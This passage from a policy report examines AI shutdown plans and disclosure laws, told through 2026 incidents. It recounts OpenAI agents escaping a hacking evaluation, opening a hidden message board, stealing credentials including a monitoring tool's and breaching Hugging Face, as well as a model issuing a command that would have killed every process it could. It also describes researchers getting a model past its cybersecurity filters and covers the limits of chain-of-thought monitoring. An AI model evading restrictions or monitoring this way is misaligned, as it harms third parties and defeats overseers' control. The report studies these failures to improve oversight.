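Replacements reduce this harm, but only if they work at short notice. A hospital that has stopped training staff to do a task by hand can't rely on them to take over when a model is shut down. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that for a few uses, such as deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, limiting the role of AI from the start may be safer than depending on a fallback.

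### The stops at OpenAI

The best-documented shutdown of 2026 followed the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives many of the times to the minute, in UTC. OpenAI's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), adds what the company's staff knew at each stage. The table also includes an unrelated pause in the internal use of a model built for long tasks, described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

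| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What OpenAI stopped, and for how long | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no stop | Leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board |
| June 27 | An alert about suspicious network activity, which staff traced to a cybersecurity evaluation | Nothing, because on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue | OpenAI reports no notice to outsiders |
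| Before July 20 | Failures by the long-task model that earlier tests had missed | Internal access to that model, until OpenAI restored it in limited form | The public, on July 20 |
| July 5 | An alert after an overloaded internal service failed, followed by signs of a break-in | The service until July 6, and cybersecurity evaluations until July 7 | The maker of the service's software, on July 6 |
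| July 19 | An alert about unusual use of internal accounts | The evaluation from that day, then the research model and its relatives between July 23 and July 29 | Hugging Face on July 20, the public on July 21 |
| August | Follow-up to the July attack | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, for two weeks | The public, on August 18 |

OpenAI's pause of its long-task model was the most orderly of these stops. Only a limited number of OpenAI staff had access, so no outside customer depended on the model. In one instance, the model tried to clear stuck processes with a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end, but the command timed out before it ran. OpenAI used the failures to build new tests and safeguards, then restored limited access. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI made the new controls deliberately cautious at first and relaxed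 them later to reduce needless interruptions. OpenAI said it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

OpenAI published this account on July 20, the day it realised that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The method had worked for a danger that staff noticed early, while only a few people were using the model. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI did not recognise the danger until its agents had already broken in.

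### Noticing took longer than stopping

The agents first obtained confidential information from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 on July 11. OpenAI's decisive alert came at 12:03 on July 19, and its staff began stopping the evaluation at 17:37 that day. The delay was about 205 hours, and 97 percent of it came before the alert. Halving the time before the alert would have shortened the delay by more than four days, while halving the response time would have shortened it by less than three hours.

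A shutdown plan can't begin until somebody notices a problem, so monitoring deserves at least as much attention as the stop. OpenAI first halted something on July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, and Hugging Face had contained that attack. The stop did help protect OpenAI, because the agents had gone back to attacking its own research systems.

OpenAI also needed help to understand what it had found. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an unidentified AI agent had broken into its systems. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, worried that its own data might be affected. The July 19 alert was about OpenAI's internal accounts, and at first nothing connected it to Hugging Face. OpenAI staff made the connection on July 20, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside account that the agents had used. Hugging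 Face confirmed that its attacker had taken some of the same credentials. If OpenAI had deleted those files, or Hugging Face had not announced the break-in, the connection would probably have taken longer to find.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that acting on earlier warnings could have prevented the attack. A stop on June 27 would have come two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The monitoring worked that day. Responders traced the activity to the right evaluation and found that agents were using an internal service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. But the on-call staff let the evaluation continue because they mistakenly thought it was safe.

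That judgement was harder to make at the time than it looks in hindsight, because the evaluation asked models to attack software and its operators had to expect some activity that looked like an attack. Security teams call an alert a "benign positive" when it correctly detects something the company has approved, such as a planned test. Staff who see too many of these alerts learn to ignore them. A better rule for this kind of evaluation would let an agent attack its assigned target but require a stop if it attacked the system running the test.

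The late-May warning failed for a different reason. One team had seen the message board, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about it or understand its significance, so they treated the incident as a damaged service and repaired it. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response. A plan requiring every report of a model evading its limits to go to one named person would have given those leaders a better chance of seeing the pattern.

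### A time limit for doubt

Some of these decisions might have gone differently under OpenAI's August rule, which requires staff to pause the work unless they can rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. The automated monitoring should alert them within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

On July 19, this rule would have required a pause by 12:33, about five hours before OpenAI began to stop the evaluation. In the meantime, the agents used stolen credentials at 14:43 to read 956 internal secrets, including credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and by 15:59 they had taken full control of an underlying machine. The rule would probably have required a pause on June 27 as well, because the staff had established that the activity was real.

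Under the new rule, the evaluation stops if nobody is sure whether an alarm is real, and continues only if somebody can show that it is false. In June, the evaluation continued unless somebody made a case for stopping it. As with the rule that a developer must add safeguards when it can't rule out a danger, this makes most sense where a mistaken stop does little harm, as with an internal evaluation, which can usually start again the next day.

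But the 30 minutes count from the moment the monitoring detects something, so the rule would not have shortened the eight days before the July 19 alert. Shortening that period depends on better detection. OpenAI's new monitoring examines models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. Fortune notes that research, including work by Anthropic, has found that this reasoning does not always accurately describe what a model is doing or why. OpenAI says it designs its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in this reasoning.

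Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argues that real-time monitoring is necessary because a model could disable a company's controls before staff can stop it. The theft of the monitoring tool's credentials makes this a practical concern, although OpenAI does not report that the agents used them to switch off any monitoring. Shutdown controls should therefore run on separate systems, with passwords that the model can't access.

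### Checking the stop and deciding to restart

OpenAI stopped the evaluation within hours of the alert but took ten days to stop the last copy of the model behind the attack. By July 23, staff had reported that all work involving the model's family had ended, and OpenAI had locked down the weights. On July 25 the company stopped all training and inference related to the model and its derivatives. On July 29 it found and shut down one more saved version from the same family, which was still running with little traffic.

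The leftover copy shows why a shutdown plan needs a list of every running version. Staff found it six days after reporting that the shutdown was complete. A copy with little traffic is easy to overlook because it uses few resources and few people would notice if it stopped. This one could still have been dangerous, since the other models in its family had already broken out of their test environment.

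OpenAI moved the model's saved versions to restricted storage instead of deleting them, removed the copies that researchers could reach, and began changing the encryption keys. Keeping the weights lets investigators study what went wrong, but somebody could still steal the model or decide to run it again. A lockdown therefore needs continuing protection and a rule about who may lift it.

The restart on July 7 was a more serious mistake than the leftover copy. After the outage, OpenAI removed the credentials that agents had been sharing, blocked the routes they had used and rebuilt the service. It then resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. Within about a day the agents were back on the internet, and by the afternoon of July 8 they had a new message board.

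O'Brien and colleagues distinguish between containing an incident, which stops it from spreading, and remedying it, which removes the cause. OpenAI had contained the July 5 break-in but had not remedied the models' tendency to break out when stuck on a task. The company later wrote that it had not yet understood the wider implications of the message board and the internet access. A restart condition could have required staff to explain why the agents had broken in, or to run a few of them under close observation first. Either might have delayed the evaluations long enough for someone to connect the July break-in with what the internal team had seen in May.

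OpenAI was more careful the second time. It decides separately for each use whether a model may run again, subject to monitoring, review, and limits on the model's environment and network access. It also did not automatically allow lower-risk cybersecurity evaluations to resume. These conditions are sensible, but they set no standard for how well the protections must perform.

In its August report, OpenAI also promised to clarify who may pause work, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart when a model misbehaves. It already had a general plan for AI safety incidents, but the new protocol would specify more precisely which teams must take part and which behaviours require a response.

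Outsiders can check only part of this account. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the incident, but only for July 7 to 13, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports. That period excludes the June alert, the decision to let the evaluation continue, and the whole shutdown from July 19. The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate key findings, but as an adviser to the company. The evidence about how quickly OpenAI detected and stopped its agents therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, although it is more believable because much of it is unflattering to the company.

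### Who told the authorities

Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement by July 16, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It did not yet know who was responsible. OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20 that its models were behind the breach, and told the public a day later. OpenAI's account of its initial response mentions contacts with the affected companies but not with any government agency, though OpenAI may have contacted agencies without reporting it.

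SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report an AI safety incident to the attorney general. If that period had started with the July 19 alert, OpenAI would have had until July 22, a day after its public announcement. If it had started with the June 27 alert, the deadline would have been June 30, eleven days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the period would have started only when a developer had enough facts to reasonably believe an incident had occurred, so the deadline, like a shutdown plan, depended on someone recognising the incident. The bill also counted only events that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have argued in June that neither condition was met.

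Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026), a law firm briefing, lists incidents that Anthropic disclosed that summer alongside OpenAI's. Anthropic announced on July 30 that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations dating back to April, so at least three months passed between the earliest of those evaluations and the public notice. Anthropic may not have noticed the breaches for some or most of that time, in which case faster reporting alone would have made little difference.

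Assodigitale reports that in August 2026 Guidelight AI Standards, a group that promotes safe practices for advanced AI, found that none of five leading developers had published a complete plan for containing a model that resists human control. It also reports that OpenAI replied that it has an internal process and has used it, and that Google replied that the study did not reflect all its safety measures. Lily Li, a privacy and AI lawyer, suggests one reason for developers' caution about publishing. If a company publishes a specific promise and then breaks it, the promise could support a claim that the company misled its customers. This risk should be smaller if a company shows its plan to officials in confidence, because customers would not have relied on the plan.

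## What developers have to tell governments

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require large AI developers to write safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Only the EU requires developers to give officials the complete framework. American officials mostly see the same edited version as the public, plus some confidential summaries and reports of past events. None of these laws requires a developer to file a shutdown plan.

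### The laws compared

California acted first, with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which has applied since January 2026. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes it as the weaker sequel to SB 1047, the vetoed bill that would have required a protocol for a full shutdown. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* says the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports. Illinois followed with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its core requirements are substantially the same as California's and New York's, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing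 by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

All three state laws rely on disclosure and leave developers to choose their own thresholds. The preamble to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* acknowledges that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care.

The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet those duties, and its *Safety & Security Chapter*, from the European Commission, covers frameworks, model reports and incidents. Companies may show that they comply in some other way, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes, so the Code's filing rules apply only to its signatories.

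| Law | Who is covered | What the developer files | With whom | Deadline for incidents | What stays confidential | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months; incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Both filings, and redacted parts of published documents | $1 million per violation |
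| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Same thresholds as California | Incident reports; a disclosure statement every two years | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Published documents follow California's model, which allows redactions | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 (in stages from January 2027) | Same thresholds as California | Statement of identity and ownership; summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports; redacted audit report | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Incident reports, internal-use summaries and unredacted audit reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
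| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice (duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026) | Providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations | Complete framework; a report on each model; incident reports | AI Office of the European Commission; national authorities for some incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Filings, under the Act's confidentiality rules | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

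The Illinois penalties are those in the text that the state Senate passed. The European maximum for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum for a single violation in any of the three US states.

The European threshold for computing power is a tenth of the American one. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to narrow the rules to the most advanced models. An office that had to read hundreds of frameworks would have less time for the most important ones.

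The state laws may not last in their present form. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes a White House order that seeks to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### What officials receive

In California, a company gives officials its framework by publishing it on its website. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets thresholds, applies safeguards, protects unreleased weights and responds to critical safety incidents. The company may redact whatever it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must generally explain what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. But the statute doesn't require it to show the full text to the state, whereas SB 1047 would have let the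 attorney general ask for it. If a company redacts the test score at which it would pause, officials may not know it either.

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that the company chooses, and the public doesn't see them. They are the nearest California comes to an early warning, because the office can learn from them about a dangerous model before its release. However, the statute doesn't list what a summary must contain, so a paragraph in which the company calls the risk acceptable might be enough.

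New York's original RAISE Act would have required developers to give their safety protocols to the relevant authorities before releasing a model, IAPP reports. The final version instead requires them to publish a framework, as California's law does. It also cuts the maximum penalties to a tenth of the original $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. Incident reports contain the same few items as California's, according to IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher.

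New York officials may be able to ask developers for more later. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a legal briefing, says the new office can make rules, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the office can consider further reporting requirements. A rule requiring companies to file their unredacted frameworks would restore much of what the legislature removed, though a developer might challenge it in court for that reason.

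From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to publish a framework and to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor can read unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act. The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material departures and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days, the company must publish a redacted copy of this report and send the same copy to the state, so the auditor will know more about the plan than the officials who enforce the law.

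To keep the auditor independent, the act bars either party from having a financial interest in the other and bars fees that depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants to keep the client has some reason to be lenient. Illinois also requires a disclosure statement from January 2027. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and three contacts, so officials will have somebody to call in an emergency, but it doesn't cover what the company would do.

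Under the European Code, the AI Office receives the plan itself. A signatory must complete its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, and must give the office unredacted access within five business days of completing it. Officials should therefore have the framework about a week before release at the latest. It has to include:

- measurable risk tiers, at least one of which the model has not reached;
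- the safeguards that the company would need at each tier;
- an estimate of when the company expects to have a model beyond the highest tier its models have reached so far;
- whether anyone outside the company, including a government, has a say in whether it goes ahead.

The AI Office also receives a report on each model, in which the company explains why it considers the risk acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. The report also includes test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. An official can compare the report with the framework to see whether the company applied its own tiers, which is much harder to do from an American summary.

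The full report is normally due by release, but the AI Office may let a company acting in good faith send it up to 15 business days later. The company must still send an interim report explaining why it went ahead. Officials could therefore first see the detailed test results about three weeks after customers started using the model.

### What the laws would have revealed in 2026

None of these laws requires a developer to notify the authorities as soon as a model reaches a threshold. When OpenAI concluded on August 6, 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, SB 53 did not require it to file anything that day. OpenAI's next summary on internal use might have mentioned the finding, but that summary could have been three months away. The law also required OpenAI to publish a summary of the risk assessment when it released the model, four weeks after the finding.

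The European report on the model would also have been due at release. The forecast in a company's framework could have given European officials an earlier hint, but a forecast that some model will reach a tier next year cannot replace notice that one has just reached it. OpenAI announced its finding a day after reaching it, much sooner than either set of rules required.

California might not have required OpenAI to report the July attack on Hugging Face. Three of the state's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and nobody has reported any of these. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer, outside a test of deception, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents got round network restrictions, and the evaluation was meant to test hacking, not deception. But OpenAI could have argued that evading a restriction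 isn't deceiving the company, or that the attack didn't demonstrate a catastrophic risk. Illinois has adopted the same four categories, so the same uncertainty applies there, despite its shorter deadline.

The European Code explicitly covers cyberattacks, even if nobody is hurt. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. On July 20, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, so a report would have been due by July 25. The rule may not have applied, however, because the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the Act is mainly about models on the European market. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* also objects that the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents.

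The deadlines also start at different points. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, and Illinois' 72 hours begin when it has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A company that spends three weeks investigating a strange alert could tell California that it discovered the incident only at the end, but in Illinois the period would probably have begun with the first solid evidence. European signatories must report even a reasonable suspicion that their model caused the harm, and can fill in missing details later.

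California's Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed from January 1, 2027. The report will combine the incidents and leave out the companies' names, but Brookings expects the strictest duties to apply to only five to eight companies, so readers may still be able to guess who was involved in a notable case. Illinois has until January 2029 to produce its first report. In Europe, the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models only since August 2, 2026, a year after the duties began, so its requests have had little time to produce visible results.

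### How close the filings come to a shutdown plan

California requires developers to describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A company can comply without naming who may order a stop, listing where its models run or setting conditions for a restart. New York and Illinois copied the requirement.

The European Code has stricter rules about the decision to stop. A signatory may develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. If it doesn't, it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safeguards and repeat its risk assessment before going ahead. The repeated assessment is a restart condition, although the company decides for itself whether it has met that condition. The company must also assign responsibility for managing its response to serious incidents.

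But a signatory doesn't have to set out the procedure for withdrawing the model, list every running copy, arrange replacements for hospitals that use it or rehearse the shutdown. The AI Office may know the tier at which a company would withdraw a model without knowing whether the company could do so outside working hours. Such a framework could miss problems like the leftover copy that OpenAI found six days after its staff had reported a complete shutdown.

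A developer could include its shutdown plan in the framework it files, and European officials could ask for one. Until then, officials who want to prepare for a shutdown have to infer the procedure from documents written for another purpose.

### How a company's own document becomes binding

Under SB 53, a large developer must comply with the framework it has published, and the attorney general can sue if it doesn't. The law makes the company's promises legally binding without legislators having to decide what they should be. This helps because the best tests and safeguards change faster than a legislature can amend a statute, but it also lets the company control how much of its conduct the state can punish.

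The penalty can therefore encourage developers to word their frameworks vaguely. A developer that promised to pause within 24 hours clearly breaks its framework if it keeps training a model that has reached the weapons threshold, but one that promised only to consider a pause probably doesn't.

Developers have more reason to leave a shutdown plan out of their frameworks than almost anything else. The plan consists largely of names, deadlines and sequences, which make it useful, but a developer that published them could violate its framework by departing from them. OpenAI, for example, gives its staff 30 minutes to establish that a critical security alert is a false alarm. If it put this rule in its framework, a response that took 31 minutes might count as a violation, and ten late responses could expose it to penalties of up to $10 million in California. If it keeps the rule as an internal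 procedure, missing the deadline doesn't violate the framework.

A company can also rewrite a promise that has become inconvenient. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, but doesn't specify which version is binding in the meantime. Signatories to the EU's code of practice have to send the AI Office an updated framework within five business days, with a log of what changed and why.

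California and Illinois forbid materially false or misleading statements about whether a company is following its framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. This rule makes it riskier for a company to break a promise quietly, but doesn't require the promise to be specific. The Illinois audit has the same limitation, because an auditor who checks whether a company followed a vague framework will usually find that it did.

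The European Code leaves less room for vague wording because it requires measurable tiers and a description of the safeguards for each, though only a "high-level" one. The Code is voluntary, so breaking a framework isn't automatically an offence in Europe. But a signatory relies on the Code to show that it complies with the Act, and breaking its framework weakens that evidence.

American legislators could reduce the problem by specifying what each framework must contain, such as a measurable trigger, the job title of the person who can order a stop, and a restart condition. A company would then also risk a penalty for omitting any of these. Legislators could also treat small failures more leniently when a company reports them promptly than when it hides them. Developers could then put a 30-minute rule in writing without risking a large penalty each time somebody was a minute late.

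### Notice that developers give voluntarily

Some company frameworks include plans to notify governments when these laws don't require it. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework said the company aimed to share information with the appropriate authorities if a model reached a critical level of capability and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The information might include test results and plans for safeguards. Google would decide whether its safeguards had dealt with the risk, and if it thought they had, officials might hear nothing about a model with a very dangerous ability. Even if the conditions were met, the framework didn't commit Google to sharing anything.

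In the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, Anthropic said it would notify a US government body if a model needed more than the company's standard safeguards. Claude Opus 4 met that condition the same month. Under this kind of rule, officials learn about a model's ability even if the company considers its safeguards adequate. xAI's framework lists notifying law enforcement as a possible response to an imminent catastrophe, but by then officials would have little time to prepare.

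In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). These measures could make it harder for a company to ignore its own plan, but they mainly concern supervision within the company, and the accord is not legally binding.

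*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate channel for reporting dangerous AI abilities. Developers and outside researchers would send a central coordinator evidence of abilities that could serve both attack and defence, such as finding software flaws. The coordinator would pass serious reports to the agencies and companies best placed to respond. The proposal follows a practice in cybersecurity, where researchers often tell a software maker about a flaw privately so that it can repair the flaw before attackers learn of it.

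With such a channel, OpenAI could have reported Astra in August for its abilities, even though it had harmed nobody. Software makers could have started looking for flaws while OpenAI was still testing its safeguards. The coordinator would need excellent security, though, because attackers who obtained its files would learn which abilities were now within reach. It would also depend on developers to report promptly, unless a law required them to.

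### Whether plans should be confidential

The case for confidentiality is stronger for a shutdown plan than for a list of thresholds. The plan would show which systems a developer switches off first, who can give the order and how its monitoring works. An attacker could use this information, as could a model trying to avoid shutdown. The risk is plausible, since OpenAI's agents stole credentials for one of its monitoring tools in July. California's legislators exempted incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests for a similar reason, finding that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

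Companies may also be franker in private. Officials most need to hear where a company doubts its own safeguards, but few companies would want rivals, customers and investors to read about those doubts. The European Code helps by stating that an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm act legal, compares this with European data-breach rules, under which a report doesn't automatically lead to sanctions, but leaves open whether the principle will hold in practice. The Code also asks signatories to describe the techniques they intend to use to develop a model further over the next six months, which are trade secrets no company would willingly show its competitors.

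Developers also risk being sued over what they publish. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties, and neither the New York act nor the Senate-passed Illinois text lets private individuals sue for violations. But California and Illinois leave duties under other laws in place. A customer or investor might still cite a specific public promise in a claim for deception or negligence, the danger Lily Li described. A confidential filing would reduce this risk but not remove it, since a court might order the company to produce the document.

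The main drawback of confidentiality is that outsiders can't check the plan. Stelling and colleagues could score twelve frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute could compare old pause pledges with new ones, because the companies had published these documents. If only officials had them, they would have to do this work themselves, and they may not have the staff. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and complained that nobody in the office had the job of following developments at the frontier.

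Confidentiality can also keep information from other officials. California must restrict internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know. It may pass incident reports to the federal government but doesn't have to, and it must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security. A federal agency that would have to respond to a biological attack might therefore never see a warning that California received. If the state did nothing about the warning, the public might not find out.

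Employees can partly remedy this. California and Illinois protect staff who work on the risk of critical incidents if they tell state or federal authorities about a serious danger or a violation. These employees may have read the unredacted plan, so they could alert officials to a gap that can't be seen in the published version. But someone would still have to be willing to risk their career, even with legal protection.

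Developers could avoid much of the conflict by dividing the plan into public and confidential parts. They could publish the thresholds, the promised response, the job title of whoever decides and the restart condition, since none of these would help an attacker much. They could file the names, network details, lists of running copies and test materials in confidence. The public part would still carry the lawsuit risk, but outsiders can't hold a company to a promise they aren't allowed to read. However, the developer decides what to redact, and may remove embarrassing details along with dangerous ones. Under the Illinois law, an auditor will see the redacted and unredacted versions, but the act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the redactions were justified.

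## What a government can do with a plan

Officials who receive a developer's plan can look for gaps in it, test the model it covers, rehearse a shutdown with the company, prepare other agencies, and order the company to act. Writing the plan may make the developer safer, but the government is no better prepared until its own staff do some of this work.

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) used three invented emergencies to assess how well the US government could cope. In one, a company uses its model to automate AI research and loses control of the result. In another, a foreign state steals the weights of a powerful model. In the third, people bypass the safeguards on a published model and use it to make biological weapons. They asked whether officials would hear of the danger, whether those officials would alert someone senior, and whether anybody could act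 in time, and found gaps at all three points. Because the emergencies are invented, the study shows where a response might fail but not how likely it is to fail.

Their recommendations, together with O'Brien and colleagues' work on shutdowns, suggest what each step needs.

| Step | Staff | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the plan for gaps | People who can model threats and forecast capabilities, as well as machine-learning engineers | The unredacted plan and the employees who would carry it out |
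| Testing the model | Evaluators, with specialists in weapons and cybersecurity | The model before release, with and without its safeguards |
| Rehearsing a shutdown | Emergency planners and someone on duty at all hours | Named contacts at the developer and its computing suppliers |
| Preparing other agencies | A coordinating office that can reach the president's advisers | Early test results, and permission to pass them on |
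| Ordering action | Lawyers, and technical staff who can choose the mildest measure that would work | A legal power, a list of running copies, and proof that the stop worked |

### Reading, testing and rehearsing

An official can't learn from a document alone whether a company's staff know the plan or would follow it. Wasil and colleagues therefore recommend regular interviews, perhaps monthly, with researchers at the three to five leading developers. Officials would ask which AI abilities worry the researchers most, how much AI is speeding up their work, and what they think of the company's safety plans. Interviews would also fill a gap in the federal rules of 2024, which required developers to report the results of safety tests but not dangers that staff noticed in other ways. For example, the OpenAI team that noticed the agents' message board in May 2026 had such information.

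The study also proposes placing government auditors inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. They would attend meetings, interview staff and see security information that the company doesn't publish. Amodei's November proposals also include independent evaluators inside companies. An auditor on site could see whether engineers really pause work when an alert goes unexplained, which the government couldn't learn from a filing. The drawbacks are that the auditor learns trade secrets and, after a year among the company's staff, may come to share their view of the risks.

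The US government relies on developers' cooperation to test their models. An executive order of June 2, 2026, told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give officials access to a model up to 30 days before release, according to S&P Global (2026). Thirty days may be enough to find a weakness and make a small repair, but probably not to rebuild a company's security. The scheme is also tied to release, and Wasil and colleagues warn that evaluators may never get reliable access to the most advanced models that companies use internally. Even good testing isn't enough if officials don't know how to respond. In Wasil and colleagues' biological scenario, about 20 American government scientists study weapons risks alongside about 50 in Britain, and national security officials have had several briefings. Those officials take the danger seriously but have little idea how the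 government should intervene.

Regular drills are meant to fix that. Wasil and colleagues want them to confirm that warnings reach the right people and to give staff practice. In a joint drill, an agency might telephone the developer's duty officer at 2 a.m. and ask the company to switch off a test copy. The developer would have to say where else the model runs and which hospitals would lose service, and officials would have to decide whether to accept that. The drill might also reveal wrong contact details on either side.

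### Getting other agencies ready

Government officials can fail to act on a warning. Wasil and colleagues describe a junior official who receives a worrying report and doesn't know whom to tell, and a senior one who dismisses it because a model that is good at AI research doesn't sound like a threat to national security. They propose a dedicated office, modelled on the White House office for pandemics, to forecast dangerous abilities, write response plans and alert the president's advisers. Each plan would name the trigger that activates it and include a simple flowchart and contact details for developers and computing suppliers. For runaway AI research, they suggest the government spend the first 48 hours halting development, securing the weights and convening experts.

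Nothing comparable would work once thieves or the public had the weights, so the study focuses mainly on prevention for those two scenarios. Early notice from a developer is most valuable in these cases, because agencies can still act before the weights spread.

China already has a general system into which such plans could fit. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, start from the country's emergency law, which divides every response into four phases, and suggest what AI developers and officials would do in each:

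- **Prevention and preparedness:** developers tie safeguards to capability thresholds and set up channels to the authorities.
- **Monitoring and early warning:** developers test their models regularly, and computing suppliers watch for models copying themselves.
- **Response and rescue:** developers restrict a dangerous model, both for the public and internally, and report the incident.
- **Recovery and reconstruction:** investigators look for causes without assigning blame, and everyone rehearses past incidents and near misses.

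China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Companies must also register many public AI services and pass a security assessment before launch, so regulators can withhold approval. Zhang and colleagues want approval to depend on a safety framework and on tests for catastrophic abilities. The assessment now covers 31 risks, mostly about content, discrimination and individual rights. A registry of public services might miss a model that a company uses only internally. The researchers acknowledge that safety frameworks mainly serve the first two phases, so China would still need to work out how to stop a model in the third.

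Governments can also draft their own side of the response in advance. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, recommends preparing "off-the-shelf" agreements that countries can adopt once a crisis creates the will to do so. Its example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits a group of gases used in refrigeration. An American-led draft had existed for years, so countries could agree quickly once the politics changed. For this to work, the main obligations must be settled, the details must be adaptable, and governments must be ready to use existing enforcement bodies. The comparison is imperfect because AI, unlike a refrigerant, changes while a draft awaits adoption. A draft that defined dangerous AI by the tests of 2024 would have needed rewriting by 2026.

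Chatham House wants each country to have emergency powers that take effect under conditions defined beforehand. Officials could demand data quickly and temporarily limit a company's operations, subject to the courts and to strict transparency. The United States had no such arrangement when it stopped a leading model in June 2026.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and had filters that blocked a wide range of cybersecurity requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went only to a small group of trusted organisations defending computer systems. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total working with Anthropic to attack Fable's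 safeguards.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that its filters should have kept it from discussing. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. A report of these findings reached the government, and at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department.

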